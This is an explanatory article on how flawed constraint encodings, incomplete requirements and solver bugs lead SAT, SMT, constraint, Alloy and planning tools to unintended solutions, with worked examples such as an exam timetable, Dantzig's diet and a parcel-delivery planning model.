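# Unintended solutions from flawed constraint encodings and formal specifications

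## What a solver guarantees and where an unwanted answer comes from

A solver, in the broad sense, is a program that takes a problem written in a formal language and searches for an answer that satisfies the text. Hospitals use solvers to draw up rotas, chip makers to look for design errors, and engineers to generate controllers for machines. The specification is the formal text that defines which answers count as correct. The encoding is the translation of a real problem into the variables and constraints of a particular solver. Because the solver works from the text alone, it can return an unintended solution, which satisfies every line but which the author would immediately reject. Machine learning researchers call a similar mismatch specification gaming, though an ordinary solver is not trained.

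### The tools and their guarantees

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and looks for an assignment, a choice of value for every variable, that makes the formula true. *Boolean Satisfiability Solvers*, by Weissenbacher, Subramanyan and Malik, defines a formula as satisfiable if such an assignment exists and unsatisfiable otherwise. The solver outputs either an assignment or "unsatisfiable", and many solvers can also supply a proof of unsatisfiability. What the output means for the real problem depends on the encoding. The formula has to be satisfiable exactly when the original problem has a solution, a condition that *Improving SAT Solvers on Orthogonal Latin Square Problems* (2026) sets out for search problems in general. Whoever writes the formula must ensure this, because the solver does not guarantee it.

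An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas about integers, real numbers, strings and other data. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) gives a tiny input asserting that an integer x is less than 3 and y is greater than 1. The output "sat" guarantees that some values meet all the assertions at once, and the solver can print such values, called a model. "Unsat" guarantees that no values do, and "unknown" guarantees neither.

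A constraint solver takes variables, a domain of possible values for each, and constraints between them. The tutorial for MiniZinc, a widely used modelling language, gives the example of colouring a map of Australia with three colours. The model has seven regions and nine constraints, each requiring two neighbouring regions to differ. Tasmania is an island and appears in no constraint, so it can be any of the three colours. The model ends with an instruction to find a solution that satisfies the constraints, and the tutorial explains that "we do not care which one". If the instruction is instead to maximise or minimise a quantity, the solver guarantees that no permitted answer scores better. In the tutorial's second example, about baking cakes for a school fete, two banana and two chocolate cakes are the most profitable batch that the ingredients allow.

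A planner takes an initial state, a goal, and a domain model that describes the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and it returns a sequence of actions. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) defines a plan as valid if each action is executable in the state where it is applied and the last state is a goal state. A valid plan need not be short. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) notes that the planner Fast Downward guarantees an optimal plan only with an admissible heuristic, which is one that never overestimates the remaining cost.

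A model checker takes a formal model of a system (its starting states and the rules by which it moves from one state to the next) and a property the system should have. It returns either a run of the model that breaks the property or a verdict that the property holds. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) gives a machine-checked proof that, for one family of methods, the model is safe if the algorithm returns "true". This guarantee does not cover differences between the model and the real device.

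A synthesis tool takes a specification and builds a controller or program that meets it for every input the system may receive, or reports that none exists. A controller's specification often consists of assumptions about what the environment will do and guarantees that the controller must meet only if those assumptions hold.

Properties for model checkers and controller synthesis usually use a few operators to describe behavior over time. G, F, X and W describe a single run of a system. An A in front means "on every run that can start from this state".

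| Operator | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| F p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| X p | p holds at the next moment |
| p W q | p holds at least until q does; if q never holds, p holds forever |
| AG p | on every possible run, p always holds |
| AF p | on every possible run, p holds sooner or later |

The requirement "every request eventually receives a grant" is written as G (request → F grant). A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this formula vacuously.

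### Answers admitted and answers wanted

S is the set of answers that the specification admits, and I is the set that its author would accept. A solver returns some member of S or shows that S is empty. It has no access to I, which exists in the author's head and perhaps in habits and regulations that nobody wrote into the specification. For a model checker, the candidate answer is the system under test, so S is the set of systems that would pass.

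A specification is underconstrained if S is not contained in I, meaning it allows at least one unintended solution. It is overconstrained if I is not contained in S, meaning it excludes at least one answer the author would have accepted. The same specification can be both underconstrained and overconstrained.

Suppose a ward manager must staff a night shift from Ana and Ben, who are qualified nurses, and Cem, a trainee. The variables a, b and c are true when the corresponding person works. The manager wants somebody on duty, and wants Cem there only with a qualified colleague. Six of the eight possible assignments are acceptable, those in which a or b is true, and they form the set I. The manager writes one constraint, "exactly one of a, b and c is true", so the set S of solutions contains Ana alone, Ben alone and Cem alone. The specification is underconstrained because Cem alone is in S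 but not in I. It is also overconstrained because Ana and Ben together, along with three other combinations, are in I but not in S.

The manager may notice neither defect. The solver may happen to return Ana alone, which is a good rota despite the bad specification, so one good answer is weak evidence that S lies inside I. But if the manager adds an objective, such as finding the lowest-cost shift, and trainees earn least, the solver must return Cem alone. Overconstraint is harder to see because the solver never returns the answers it wrongly excludes. It becomes apparent when a further requirement, such as a busy night that needs two people, leaves S empty and the solver reports that no rota exists.

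S matches I only after two repairs. Adding the constraint "not c, or a, or b" removes the combination with Cem alone from S, and loosening "exactly one" to "at least one" adds the four missing combinations.

### Three causes of an unwanted answer

The rota contains two separate mistakes. The manager was right to require that somebody be on duty, but wrongly encoded this as "exactly one". The rule about the trainee may have been missing from the requirements themselves, if the manager had never put it into words before seeing Cem's name alone on the sheet. Even a perfect encoding would then have left it out. The remaining possible cause of an unwanted answer is a solver fault, an error in the tool that makes it return an answer that doesn't satisfy the specification. Returning Ana and Ben together would have been a solver fault even if the manager had liked the result, because that answer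 is not in S.

An unwanted answer can come from a bug in the solver itself. Sun and colleagues ran about ten million generated formulas through Z3 and cvc5, two leading SMT solvers, and reported 45 bugs. Of these, 35 were crashes, which yield no answer. The other ten could have given a user a wrong answer. In six, the solver printed a model that did not satisfy the formula, and in four, the two solvers gave opposite verdicts. The formulas were mutations of inputs that had triggered earlier bugs, so these figures don't measure how often an everyday query goes wrong.

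Wrong negative verdicts are more troublesome. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a formula that requires a set B to be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, contain 0, and have four elements when united with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, yet Z3 in its default configuration returned "unsat". Philipp's tests also showed that clasp, a solver for rule-based programs, had reported a suboptimal answer as optimal, although it found the better answer under a different setting. The maintainers of clasp fixed that defect within three days of the report.

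An encoding can be wrong even when the solver's result has been verified. Gippini Requeijo (2026), in *Links of minimum degree and exact covering numbers*, determined 25 values in combinatorics by having a solver refute 2,370 formulas, each generated by two separately built encoders. A checker proved correct down to its machine code accepted all 4,740 refutations. Readers therefore don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust, among other things, that the formulas match the mathematical definitions. *Myrvold's Results on Orthogonal Triples of 10 × 10 Latin Squares* (2025) notes that an earlier SAT-based proof that no projective plane of order ten exists also relies on an unverified encoding. Published standards contain similar slips. The SMT-LIB standard's text for converting a bit-vector to a floating-point number, read literally, disagrees with Z3 on 12,867 inputs, and Philipp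 had to implement the evidently intended meaning.

No checker can detect an incomplete requirement, because the missing part is not in its input. Philipp's project used verified checkers for every solver answer it relied on, but Philipp still names the specifications as the remaining risk, arguing that nobody can prove a specification adequate.

How often each cause occurs is hard to say. The best count comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three server systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols, although the team spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included them. Two were in specifications. One of these specifications did not guarantee that the server carries out each request exactly once, so a duplicated network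 packet could cause behavior the client didn't expect without contradicting the proof. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, make the general point that a specification "may promise too little or too much".

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, two of which could let an incorrect program pass. The other eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code between the proved part and the operating system. One server, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network always delivers a whole client request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. These cases are closest to a wrong encoding, since the formal description of the program's surroundings was false. The study covered only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, so the proportions mean little. It also excluded faults in the core verifier, which biases the count of solver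 faults downward. It does show that a proof can be correct while the parts around it contain mistakes.

### Checking the answer against the specification

A solver fault needs a bug report, a wrong encoding needs an edit, and an incomplete requirement means reconsidering what one wanted. The easiest way to start telling them apart is to check the answer against the specification with a different program from the one that produced it. For a satisfiable formula, this means substituting the assignment back in, which *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes as a routine step for every modified solver. For plans, the standard tool is VAL, a validator that executes the actions one by one, tests each precondition, and then tests the goal in the final state.

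*Uncaught negation in goal* (pgj, 2021), a bug report filed against Fast Downward in February 2021, illustrates this step. The user's planning problem had a goal that required a fact, p17, to be both true and false, and Fast Downward returned a plan with no actions as a solution. A developer reduced the case to a problem with no actions, a single fact p that starts out true, and the goal "not p and p". The empty plan leaves p true, so "not p" fails and the plan is not in S. No plan can meet this goal, so S is empty and the correct output was "unsolvable".

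The developer traced the error to the translator, which rewrites the user's text into an internal format before the search begins. The translator had simplified the contradictory goal to an empty one, so a plan of length zero was correct for the problem the search received. A later report, *Translator ignores predicates unused by actions* (mkatz, 2022), described the likely cause of both errors, which was that the translator dropped facts that no action mentions, even when the goal depended on them. Fixing that bug seems to have resolved the earlier case too, since a developer could no longer reproduce it in 2024.

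The check has to use the text the author wrote, because the empty plan would have passed a check against the translator's output. Philipp found the same kind of error in Sundance, a new SMT solver that ignores the commands for withdrawing earlier assertions. On some inputs it answers "unsat" with a valid proof that a verified checker accepts, but the proof is for a different problem from the one it was given. Validators can also be wrong. The documentation of INVAL, a second plan validator written to complement VAL, says that VAL has bugs and recommends treating a disagreement between the two as a sign of a flaw in one of them or an ambiguity in the planning language.

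An answer that passes the check is in S, and the tool has done what it guarantees. The author then has to ask whether the requirement, as stated in ordinary words before encoding, ruled this answer out. If it did, the encoding is wrong; otherwise, the requirement was incomplete.

When a solver reports "no solution", there is no answer to substitute into the constraints, so the verdict must be checked another way, such as with a proof that a small program can verify. In a small example from Philipp, the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" have no satisfying assignment. The first two together force x to be true, and then the third forces y to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. Real proofs run to gigabytes, and the programs that check them have had bugs. One popular checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as octal and so accepted a refutation of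 a satisfiable formula. Planning poses a more fundamental problem. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that short certificates cannot exist for every unsolvable planning problem unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. They built a planner encoding with a machine-checked proof of correctness and, by using it as a reference, found that a well-known planner, Madagascar, sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

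An author who already knows one acceptable answer can run a simpler test by checking whether that answer satisfies the constraints. On the busy night, the manager can set a and b to true by hand and see which constraint is violated. It is "exactly one", so that constraint is too strict. Gippini Requeijo ran this kind of test for each of the 25 values. Each time, a known construction with one more block than the refuted number should satisfy the same kind of formula, and it did under both encoders. Gippini Requeijo treats these controls as evidence against an encoding error, not as proof that there is none.

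## Writing a constraint model and reading its first solutions

The ward rota had eight possible assignments, few enough to check by hand. Most real problems have far too many, so the author has to judge the specification from a handful of solutions. The possible assignments for an exam timetable can still be counted exactly, but there are already enough of them that the author could miss a mistake.

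A school needs to schedule three exams, A, B and C, in three time slots, 1, 2 and 3, with each exam in a slot of its own. The modeller gives the solver nine Boolean variables, one for each pair of exam and slot, so that A1 is true when exam A takes place in slot 1. The modeller first thinks of two constraints. "Every exam has a slot" becomes three clauses, such as "A1 or A2 or A3", and "every slot is used" becomes three more, such as "A1 or B1 or C1".

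The six clauses allow an exam to take place more than once. If each exam took place only once, the clauses would be sufficient, because three exams can then fill three slots only by taking one each. As written, each exam can have any of seven non-empty sets of slots, so 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 assignments satisfy the first constraint. Of these, 78 leave at least one slot empty, and the remaining 265 satisfy both constraints. Only six of the 265 are intended, one for each order of the three exams. The table groups the 265 by the number of sittings, which is the number of true variables.

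| Sittings | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 6 | 45 | 90 | 78 | 36 | 9 | 1 |

The six solutions with three sittings are the intended ones. In the single solution with nine, every exam takes place in every slot.

The fix is to add a "not both" clause, such as "not A1 or not A2", for each exam and each pair of slots. These nine clauses remove the other 259 solutions and keep the six good ones.

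Everyone at the school would have agreed that an exam takes place once, so this is a wrong encoding, not an incomplete requirement. On paper, people write one slot next to each exam, which prevents an exam from being in two slots. A MiniZinc model can do the same with one variable per exam that takes the value 1, 2 or 3. This gives 27 possible assignments, and requiring that every slot is used leaves exactly the six valid ones. If the modeler switches to Booleans, the encoding no longer prevents an exam from being in two slots.

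Krings, Leuschel and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Three is a Crowd* with a century-old chess puzzle. The puzzle is to place a total of 51 queens, rooks, bishops and knights on one board so that no piece attacks another of its own kind. In their high-level version, the board is a function from squares to pieces, so a square cannot hold two pieces. Their SAT version has a separate variable for each kind of piece on each square, so they had to add a rule that two pieces cannot share a square.

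### Why graph colouring tolerates the same omission

Graph colouring generalises map colouring, with vertices in place of regions. *A Customized SAT-based Solver for Graph Coloring* (2025) gives the standard encoding, which has a variable for each vertex and colour and three groups of clauses: each vertex has at least one colour, no vertex has two, and no two neighbours share one. The second group corresponds to the nine clauses missing from the timetable, but here it can be left out. Subercaseaux, Przybocki and Heule (2026) point out in *Coloring Queens with Thousands of Encodings* that any solution giving some vertices several colours can be turned into one giving each vertex a single colour.

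To do this, one keeps any one of the colours assigned to each vertex and drops the rest. Each clause about neighbours only prevents two variables from both being true, so changing a variable from true to false cannot violate it. The only clauses that need a true variable are those requiring at least one colour per vertex, and the remaining colour satisfies them.

The timetable also has clauses that require every slot to be used, and these too need true variables. Suppose exam A sits in slots 1 and 2 while B and C share slot 3. Dropping either of A's sittings leaves a slot empty. In 18 of the 265 solutions, two exams have the same slot as their only slot, so dropping sittings cannot produce an intended timetable. The other 247 are intended timetables or contain one. A clerk who removed extra sittings from the solver's output by hand would therefore usually succeed, and might take much longer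 to discover the error in the encoding.

Whether an omission does harm depends on the other constraints. If the author had written "no two exams share a slot" in place of "every slot is used", the nine missing clauses would not have mattered. Three exams in separate slots would fill all three, leaving none for a second sitting. Subercaseaux and colleagues colour an n × n chessboard with n colours so that no colour repeats in a row, column or diagonal. They add clauses that look just like "every slot is used", requiring every colour to appear in every row and column. These clauses are safe because they already follow from the other constraints.

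There is seldom a good reason to leave out the "not both" clauses. Subercaseaux and colleagues compared 1,584 encodings of their problem and found that enforcing exactly one colour per square tends to make the solver faster. *SAT Encoding of Partial Ordering Models for Graph Coloring Problems* (2024) calls the at-most-one rule not strictly necessary but reports worse performance without it in initial experiments. Leaving the clauses out also makes solution counts unreliable. On the MiniZinc tutorial's map, a solver without them would list seven possibilities for Tasmania, one for each non-empty set of colours, instead of three.

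Authors sometimes exclude good answers on purpose, too. Any permutation of the colours in a colouring gives another colouring, so Subercaseaux and colleagues can fix the colours of the first row as 1, 2, 3 and so on. This overconstrains the specification harmlessly, since the question is only whether a colouring exists. But in a timetable, slot 1 might be Monday morning and slot 3 Friday afternoon. Fixing exam A in slot 1 "without loss of generality" would then exclude four of the six good timetables, and one of those four might be the only timetable that suits the teachers.

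### Looking for a missing constraint

The solver's first timetable may well be good, because a solver that sets variables to false whenever it can tends towards solutions with few sittings, and those with the fewest are all correct. The author therefore needs to see more than one timetable.

To get another solution, the author can add a blocking clause, which rules out the assignment just found, and run the solver again. When the solver reports "unsatisfiable", the list is complete. Möhle, Sebastiani and Biere (2021), in *On Enumerating Short Projected Models*, warn that there can be exponentially many solutions and that adding a blocking clause for each can slow the solver badly. They therefore shorten each solution by dropping the variables that aren't needed to satisfy the formula. This makes the blocking clause shorter too, so it rules out many assignments at once.

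Shortening a solution helps with diagnosis as well as speed. If A1, B2 and C3 are true, all six clauses of the faulty timetable hold whatever the other six variables are. One blocking clause, "not A1 or not B2 or not C3", therefore removes 2⁶ = 64 solutions. The shortened solution also shows the author the mistake, which is that A2 can be either true or false when A1 is true. Fifteen such clauses, with three or four variables each, remove all 265 solutions.

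Another way to find a missing constraint is to ask for extreme solutions. Maximising the number of sittings makes the error obvious, because the solver returns the timetable in which every exam takes place in every slot. Minimising it gives one of the six good timetables, which hides the error. An author who doesn't yet know what is missing should therefore try both.

Some errors are easier to see in a drawing than in a list of true variables. Krings and colleagues say that subtle errors in constraint models can go unnoticed for quite some time, and they place small chessboards among their formal text to show which squares a rook, bishop or knight attacks. *Supercharging Plant Configurations using Z3*, by Bjørner, Levatich and colleagues, describes a much larger model, of a car maker's production lines with hundreds of stations and around ten thousand tasks. The team found graph drawings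 highly effective for communicating assumptions about what makes a line well formed and for finding violations of them. Writing the formal model also exposed data-entry errors in the company's records.

An author who can already think of a bad answer can test for it directly. Setting A1 and A2 to true and asking for a solution should give "unsatisfiable". If the solver finds a solution, a constraint is missing. The online book Practical Alloy, in *Encoding trace scenarios*, describes how to write such a test for behaviour over time. Its example is a user who uploads a file, shares it twice, downloads it once, deletes it and empties the trash. The author can keep these tests with the specification and rerun them after each edit. They catch only mistakes that somebody has thought of, but each solution the author rejects can become a new test. Some tools also learn constraints from rejected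 solutions.

### Alloy and minimal instances

Alloy is a modelling language for describing sets of objects and the relations between them. Its analyzer looks for instances, which are concrete examples that satisfy the description up to a chosen size. People often use it to explore a model before they have any property to check. According to course notes from Wellesley College, Alloy's principal creator, Daniel Jackson, remarked that an empty program does nothing but an empty model "allows all behavior".

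A first instance can therefore be disappointing. Suppose the author declares exams and slots in Alloy and requires that every exam has a slot and every slot is used. An instance with no exams and no slots satisfies both rules because nothing violates them. The author usually then adds a line requiring some exams to exist, and finds that a single exam in a single slot also satisfies the model. These trivial instances are mild unintended solutions, and a beginner quickly learns from them that Alloy enforces only the constraints stated in the model.

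Further instances arrive in no useful order. *Abstract Alloy Instances* (2023) describes the burden this puts on users, who must check large instances for correctness even though parts of them are arbitrary. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) presents a modified version of Alloy that shows only minimal instances, from which nothing can be removed without breaking a rule. The user can then add to an instance step by step and ask what else it could consistently contain.

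Minimal instances do not reliably reveal missing constraints. If a specification allows an empty instance, that is the only minimal one. With three exams and three slots fixed, the faulty timetable has fifteen minimal solutions. Six are the good timetables, and in the other nine, one exam takes two slots while the other two exams share the third. A user of a minimal-instance tool would probably come across one of these nine before long. But each combines two faults, and someone who sees two exams in slot 3 might well forbid sharing without noticing that the other exam has two slots. Forbidding sharing happens to fix everything in this example, as the earlier calculation showed, but with four slots and no requirement to fill them all, an exam could still take two.

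*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar narrowing of attention among students in a logic course at Brown University. The students had modelled a garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. Their collector counted references to each memory cell, a method that fails when cells refer to each other in a cycle. The students had to study counterexamples and write a constraint that banned cycles of every length. A group of 35 saw only minimal counterexamples, and a group of 25 saw only maximal ones, the largest that fit within the size limit.

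Twenty-eight of the 35 students in the first group gave up on the special output and went back to ordinary Alloy. Of the seven who kept using it, three wrote a correct constraint. Three others banned only cells that refer to themselves, the shortest possible cycle and the one that minimal counterexamples show. Their constraint would still have allowed two cells to refer to each other. Maximal counterexamples contained longer cycles, but only two of the 15 students who kept using them wrote a correct constraint. The researchers suspect that students missed the longer cycles because of the drawings, in which self-references stand out but a cycle of two cells appears as a single line with an arrowhead at each end.

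Too many participants dropped out to rank the two kinds of output from these numbers, and the study gives no success rate for ordinary Alloy as a comparison. The results do show that students found both kinds frustrating and that a mathematically neat choice of example can suggest too narrow a repair. A thesis from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, tested minimal counterexamples on paid online workers and found that they helped in some cases and did harm in others.

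A later tool, Amalgam, explains the contents of an instance instead of choosing a different one. Nelson, Danas and colleagues explain in *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"* that they built it because a single instance shows what is possible but leaves users to work out what is necessary. Danas and colleagues tested its explanations with a specification of a cat club whose members were defined as the connections of a cat named Kitty Bacon. No cat could be its own friend, so the definition left Kitty Bacon out of the club. Of 35 students who saw Amalgam's explanations, 23 chose the right correction from three candidates, while six chose one that broke an earlier definition. In a comparison group of 28 who saw an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, 22 chose correctly and none chose the edit that broke the earlier definition. The extra constraint in the core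 seems to have reminded them of what else their edit might affect. Online workers given simpler puzzles in plain English did better with Amalgam's explanations, so which method works better probably depends on the task.

The most encouraging results come from showing people invalid instances as well as valid ones. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recruited 848 people online, showed them 12 instances of a hidden specification, and then asked them to sort new instances into valid and invalid. Some participants saw only valid instances, while for others every third instance was invalid and labelled as such. In a puzzle about family dinners, participants who had seen invalid instances sorted 84% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 69% for those who had seen only valid ones. The gains in two other puzzles were smaller, from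 69% to 77% and from 72% to 76%, and were not statistically significant. Showing several valid instances side by side made no difference.

Dyer and colleagues produced useful invalid instances by asking the solver to violate one constraint and satisfy all the others. Negating the whole specification would have given nonsense that broke many rules at once. In the timetable, replacing "slot 3 is used" with its opposite might put A in slot 1 and both B and C in slot 2. If the author thinks this timetable is fine, the constraint is too strict. The method is therefore a good test for overconstraint, but it cannot find a missing constraint, because there is nothing to negate.

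Users have only a little attention to divide among these techniques. Dyer and colleagues logged about 41,000 runs by students in a formal methods course. When students looked at more than one instance, they viewed a median of five and rarely went past 12. The order in which a tool presents instances therefore matters a good deal.

### Undefined values

A constraint can also mean something different from what its author expects when part of it has no value. Common causes are division by zero and out-of-range array access, such as asking for the fourth entry of a list of three. *The proper treatment of undefinedness in constraint languages* (2009) sets out three semantics for such expressions. If there are only three exams, the constraint "not (slot[4] = 1)" makes the whole specification fail under one of these semantics. Under another, the comparison is false, so its negation is true and the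 constraint has no effect.

Alloy avoids undefined values. *A Constraint Solver for Software Engineering* (Torlak, 2009) explains that looking up something that isn't there gives the empty set. This is convenient, but it can surprise a model's author. The rule "the slot of every exam is among the morning slots" checks whether one set is contained in another, and the empty set is contained in every set. An exam with no slot therefore counts as a morning exam. The rule works as intended only if another constraint gives every exam a slot.

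Bjørner and colleagues had to choose a convention of this kind for their car factory. Some stations in their data have a marker, and a process may have to come before or after the stations with a given marker. For the many processes with no such requirement, the formula takes the earliest or latest station of an empty set. The team defined these values as plus or minus infinity, whichever imposes no restriction. The same convention would also impose no restriction when a process names a marker that no station has, so the team added a separate rule that all processes naming such a marker must be on the same line.

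Planners differ in how they handle undefined values, so the same problem description can admit a plan under one planner and exclude it under another. In the standard planning language, a condition that involves an undefined number cannot hold. But *Undefinedness in Planning with Arrays* (Davesa, Espasa and colleagues, 2025) cites the documentation of a popular planning library, which says that some planners accept an undefined value in an "or" if another part is true.

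Davesa and colleagues add arrays to the language and offer two ways to handle an array access outside the range. The restrictive mode stops with an error. In the permissive mode, the result depends on the surrounding operator. An "and" with an undefined part is undefined, while an "or" ignores undefined parts unless every part is undefined. An implication "if a then b" is treated as "not a, or b".

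Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, illustrates the permissive mode. The "move" action has a rule that if the direction is right, the cell to the right must be empty. The last column has no cell to its right, so there the rule reduces to "the direction is not right". The player can't walk off the board but can still move in other directions. The modeller gets the intended behaviour without writing a special case for the edge.

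The same leniency can hide a mistake. In another of their examples, the author accidentally allows a row number one too high. The permissive mode silently removes the resulting actions because they could never apply. The removal is harmless here, but the author gets no warning that the range was wrong. The restrictive mode would have reported the mistake, but it would also have rejected the Sokoban model. A cautious author might run the restrictive mode first, check each reported error, and switch to the permissive mode once the only errors left come from deliberate choices.

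### What an objective adds

An objective exposed the mistake in the ward rota, but an objective can also hide a mistake. If the school minimises the number of sittings to save on supervision, the faulty specification always produces a correct timetable. If the school later maximises students' choice of dates instead, the same specification schedules every exam in every slot.

In linear programming, the variables are quantities such as kilograms of food. The objective is a weighted sum of these quantities with fixed weights, and each constraint limits another such sum. The constraints define a region with flat sides. Along any straight line through the region, the objective changes at a constant rate, so unless that rate is zero, moving in one direction improves the objective until a constraint blocks the way. If there is a best value, some corner of the region attains it.

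Suppose a diet contains only bread and bouillon cubes, and the aim is to maximise dry weight within a daily limit of 1,500 calories. A slice of bread has 100 calories and 30 grams of dry weight, and a cube has 5 calories and 4 grams. The possible diets form a triangle with corners at no food, 15 slices of bread, and 300 cubes. These corners give 0, 450 and 1,200 grams, so the optimum is 300 cubes. No diet in the middle of the triangle is better than the best corner, although a person would choose one there. If the author adds a limit of three cubes, the new optimum is 14.85 slices and three cubes, the most the new limit allows.

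An omitted limit thus produces an answer as extreme as the remaining constraints permit. If no constraint limits the objective, it has no best value, and the MiniZinc specification requires a warning. A finite answer such as 300 cubes produces no warning, even when it results from an omitted limit.

In 1947 a team tested the simplex method, George Dantzig's algorithm for solving linear programs, on the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet, using data from the economist George Stigler. The problem had nine equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 man-days to find the optimum of $39.69 a year. Stigler's estimate, found without the method, was only 24 cents higher. The simplex method finds an optimum at a corner of the feasible region, where a system with nine equations has non-zero amounts of at most nine foods, so even a correct optimum is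 a monotonous diet.

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* how he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He entered data for over 500 foods and limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Since dieters are always hungry, he maximised the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

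The first diet was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of its weight counted toward fullness. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again. The second diet called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, his doctor told him, most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

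Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, and by his account this is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The third diet included two pounds of bran. His wife Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate it, so they set a limit on bran. The fourth diet was almost the same but had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of bran. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

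The vinegar resulted from wrong data and the cubes from an incomplete requirement, since the official guidelines relied on common sense that the computer did not have. Repairing one food at a time is slow, as the bran and molasses show, because each new limit moves the optimum to a neighbouring corner of the feasible region, which may be nearly as bad. A limit on salt or fibre would have covered many foods at once. The NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* still presents a maximum number of servings as an optional way to improve the menu.

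### Installing and removing packages

Software package installation is an everyday example of both the empty instance and the extreme optimum. A Linux system consists of thousands of packages, many of which depend on others. Torlak describes installation as a constraint problem in which the installer looks for a set of packages that includes the new one and meets all dependencies. If existing packages conflict with the new one, the installer must identify and remove them.

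A dependency is an implication. If the editor is installed, its library must be too, so removing the editor satisfies the dependency just as well as installing the library. Just as a timetable with no exams breaks no rules, a system with no packages has no unmet dependencies.

Suppose a user has version 1 of an editor, which needs version 1 of a library, and asks to install a new image viewer. The viewer needs version 2 of the library, and the two library versions cannot coexist. Version 2 of the editor works with the new library. Two sets of packages meet every constraint. Both contain the viewer and the new library, but one also contains the new editor, and the other contains no editor. If the installer minimises download size or the number of packages, it must choose the second set and delete the user's editor.

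Some requests are impossible without removing packages, so forbidding all removals would be too strict. The European research project Mancoosi, which ran from 2008 to 2011, instead had users rank their criteria. The solver first minimises the most important quantity and uses the next one only to break ties. The project's standard rankings included "paranoid", which minimises the number of removed packages and then the number of changed ones, and "trendy", which minimises removals and then the number of out-of-date packages. An upgrade does not count as a removal, so both rankings keep the editor in this example.

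A solver that accepts only one objective can get the same effect with weights. If at most 1,000 packages can change, minimising (1,001 × removals) + changes gives the "paranoid" ranking, because avoiding one removal always outweighs any number of extra changes. If both weights were 1, the solver might remove one package to avoid changing two others. The package manager for the OCaml programming language, opam, still uses ranked criteria of this kind and lets users supply their own.

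The ranking is only a preference. If no version 2 of the editor exists, the only way to install the viewer is to remove the editor, and the solver returns that solution under either ranking. The criteria also count all packages equally, so losing one essential program scores better than losing two unused games. A user who needs the editor has to add "some version of the editor is installed" as a constraint, and the solver will then report that the viewer cannot be installed.

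## Modelling actions and goals for an automated planner

A planner has to choose the steps that lead to an end state, whereas a package installer chooses only which packages the system should end up with. The author of a planning problem must therefore describe what each available action requires and what it changes. A mistake in that description can make an impossible plan count as valid. If the actions are described correctly but the goal is incomplete, the plan works in the real world but may do damage that nobody thought to exclude.

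### Facts, actions and a parcel delivery

The simplest standard way to describe actions is STRIPS, which takes its name from an early planning program. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), define a STRIPS problem by four parts: a finite set F of facts, an initial state I, a set A of actions and a goal G. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a). The action is possible in a state s if s contains everything in Pre(a), and it leads to the state

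(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Facts on neither list keep their value. A state satisfies the goal if it contains everything in G.

Suppose a van at a depot holds a parcel for a customer. The goal consists of two facts: the parcel is at the customer's house, and the van is at the depot. The modeller defines two kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
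|---|---|---|---|
| drive from x to y | van at x | van at y | van at x |
| hand over | van at customer, parcel in van | parcel at customer | parcel in van |

The shortest plan has three steps: drive to the customer, hand over the parcel and drive back.

If the author forgets the precondition "van at customer", the only remaining precondition for the hand-over is "parcel in van". That is true at the start, so the driver can hand over the parcel without leaving the depot. This one-step plan achieves the whole goal, "parcel at customer" and "van at depot", even though the van never took the parcel to the customer.

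If the author instead forgets the delete effect of driving, the state after one drive contains both "van at depot" and "van at customer". The hand-over is then possible, and the goal holds after two steps with no return trip.

A plan validator such as VAL accepts both plans because it checks them only against the model. Validation can therefore expose a solver fault but not a false description of the world. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a planning course, recommends VAL mainly to students who are writing their own planner or who find that one planner solves a problem when others can't. It gives an example of the second case, in which an action makes a fact false at its start but requires the same fact to stay true throughout, so the action can never take place. A bug in the planner YAHSP lets it return plans with such actions, while other planners correctly find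 no plan, and students may then blame the wrong planners. A validator helps here because YAHSP's plan breaks the model's rules.

Forgetting a precondition or a delete effect in a STRIPS model keeps every plan of the correct model and may add others. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis et al., 2026) proves that adding preconditions, adding delete effects or removing add effects never increases the number of plans. STRIPS preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, so making more facts true in a state never rules out an action or stops the state from satisfying the goal.

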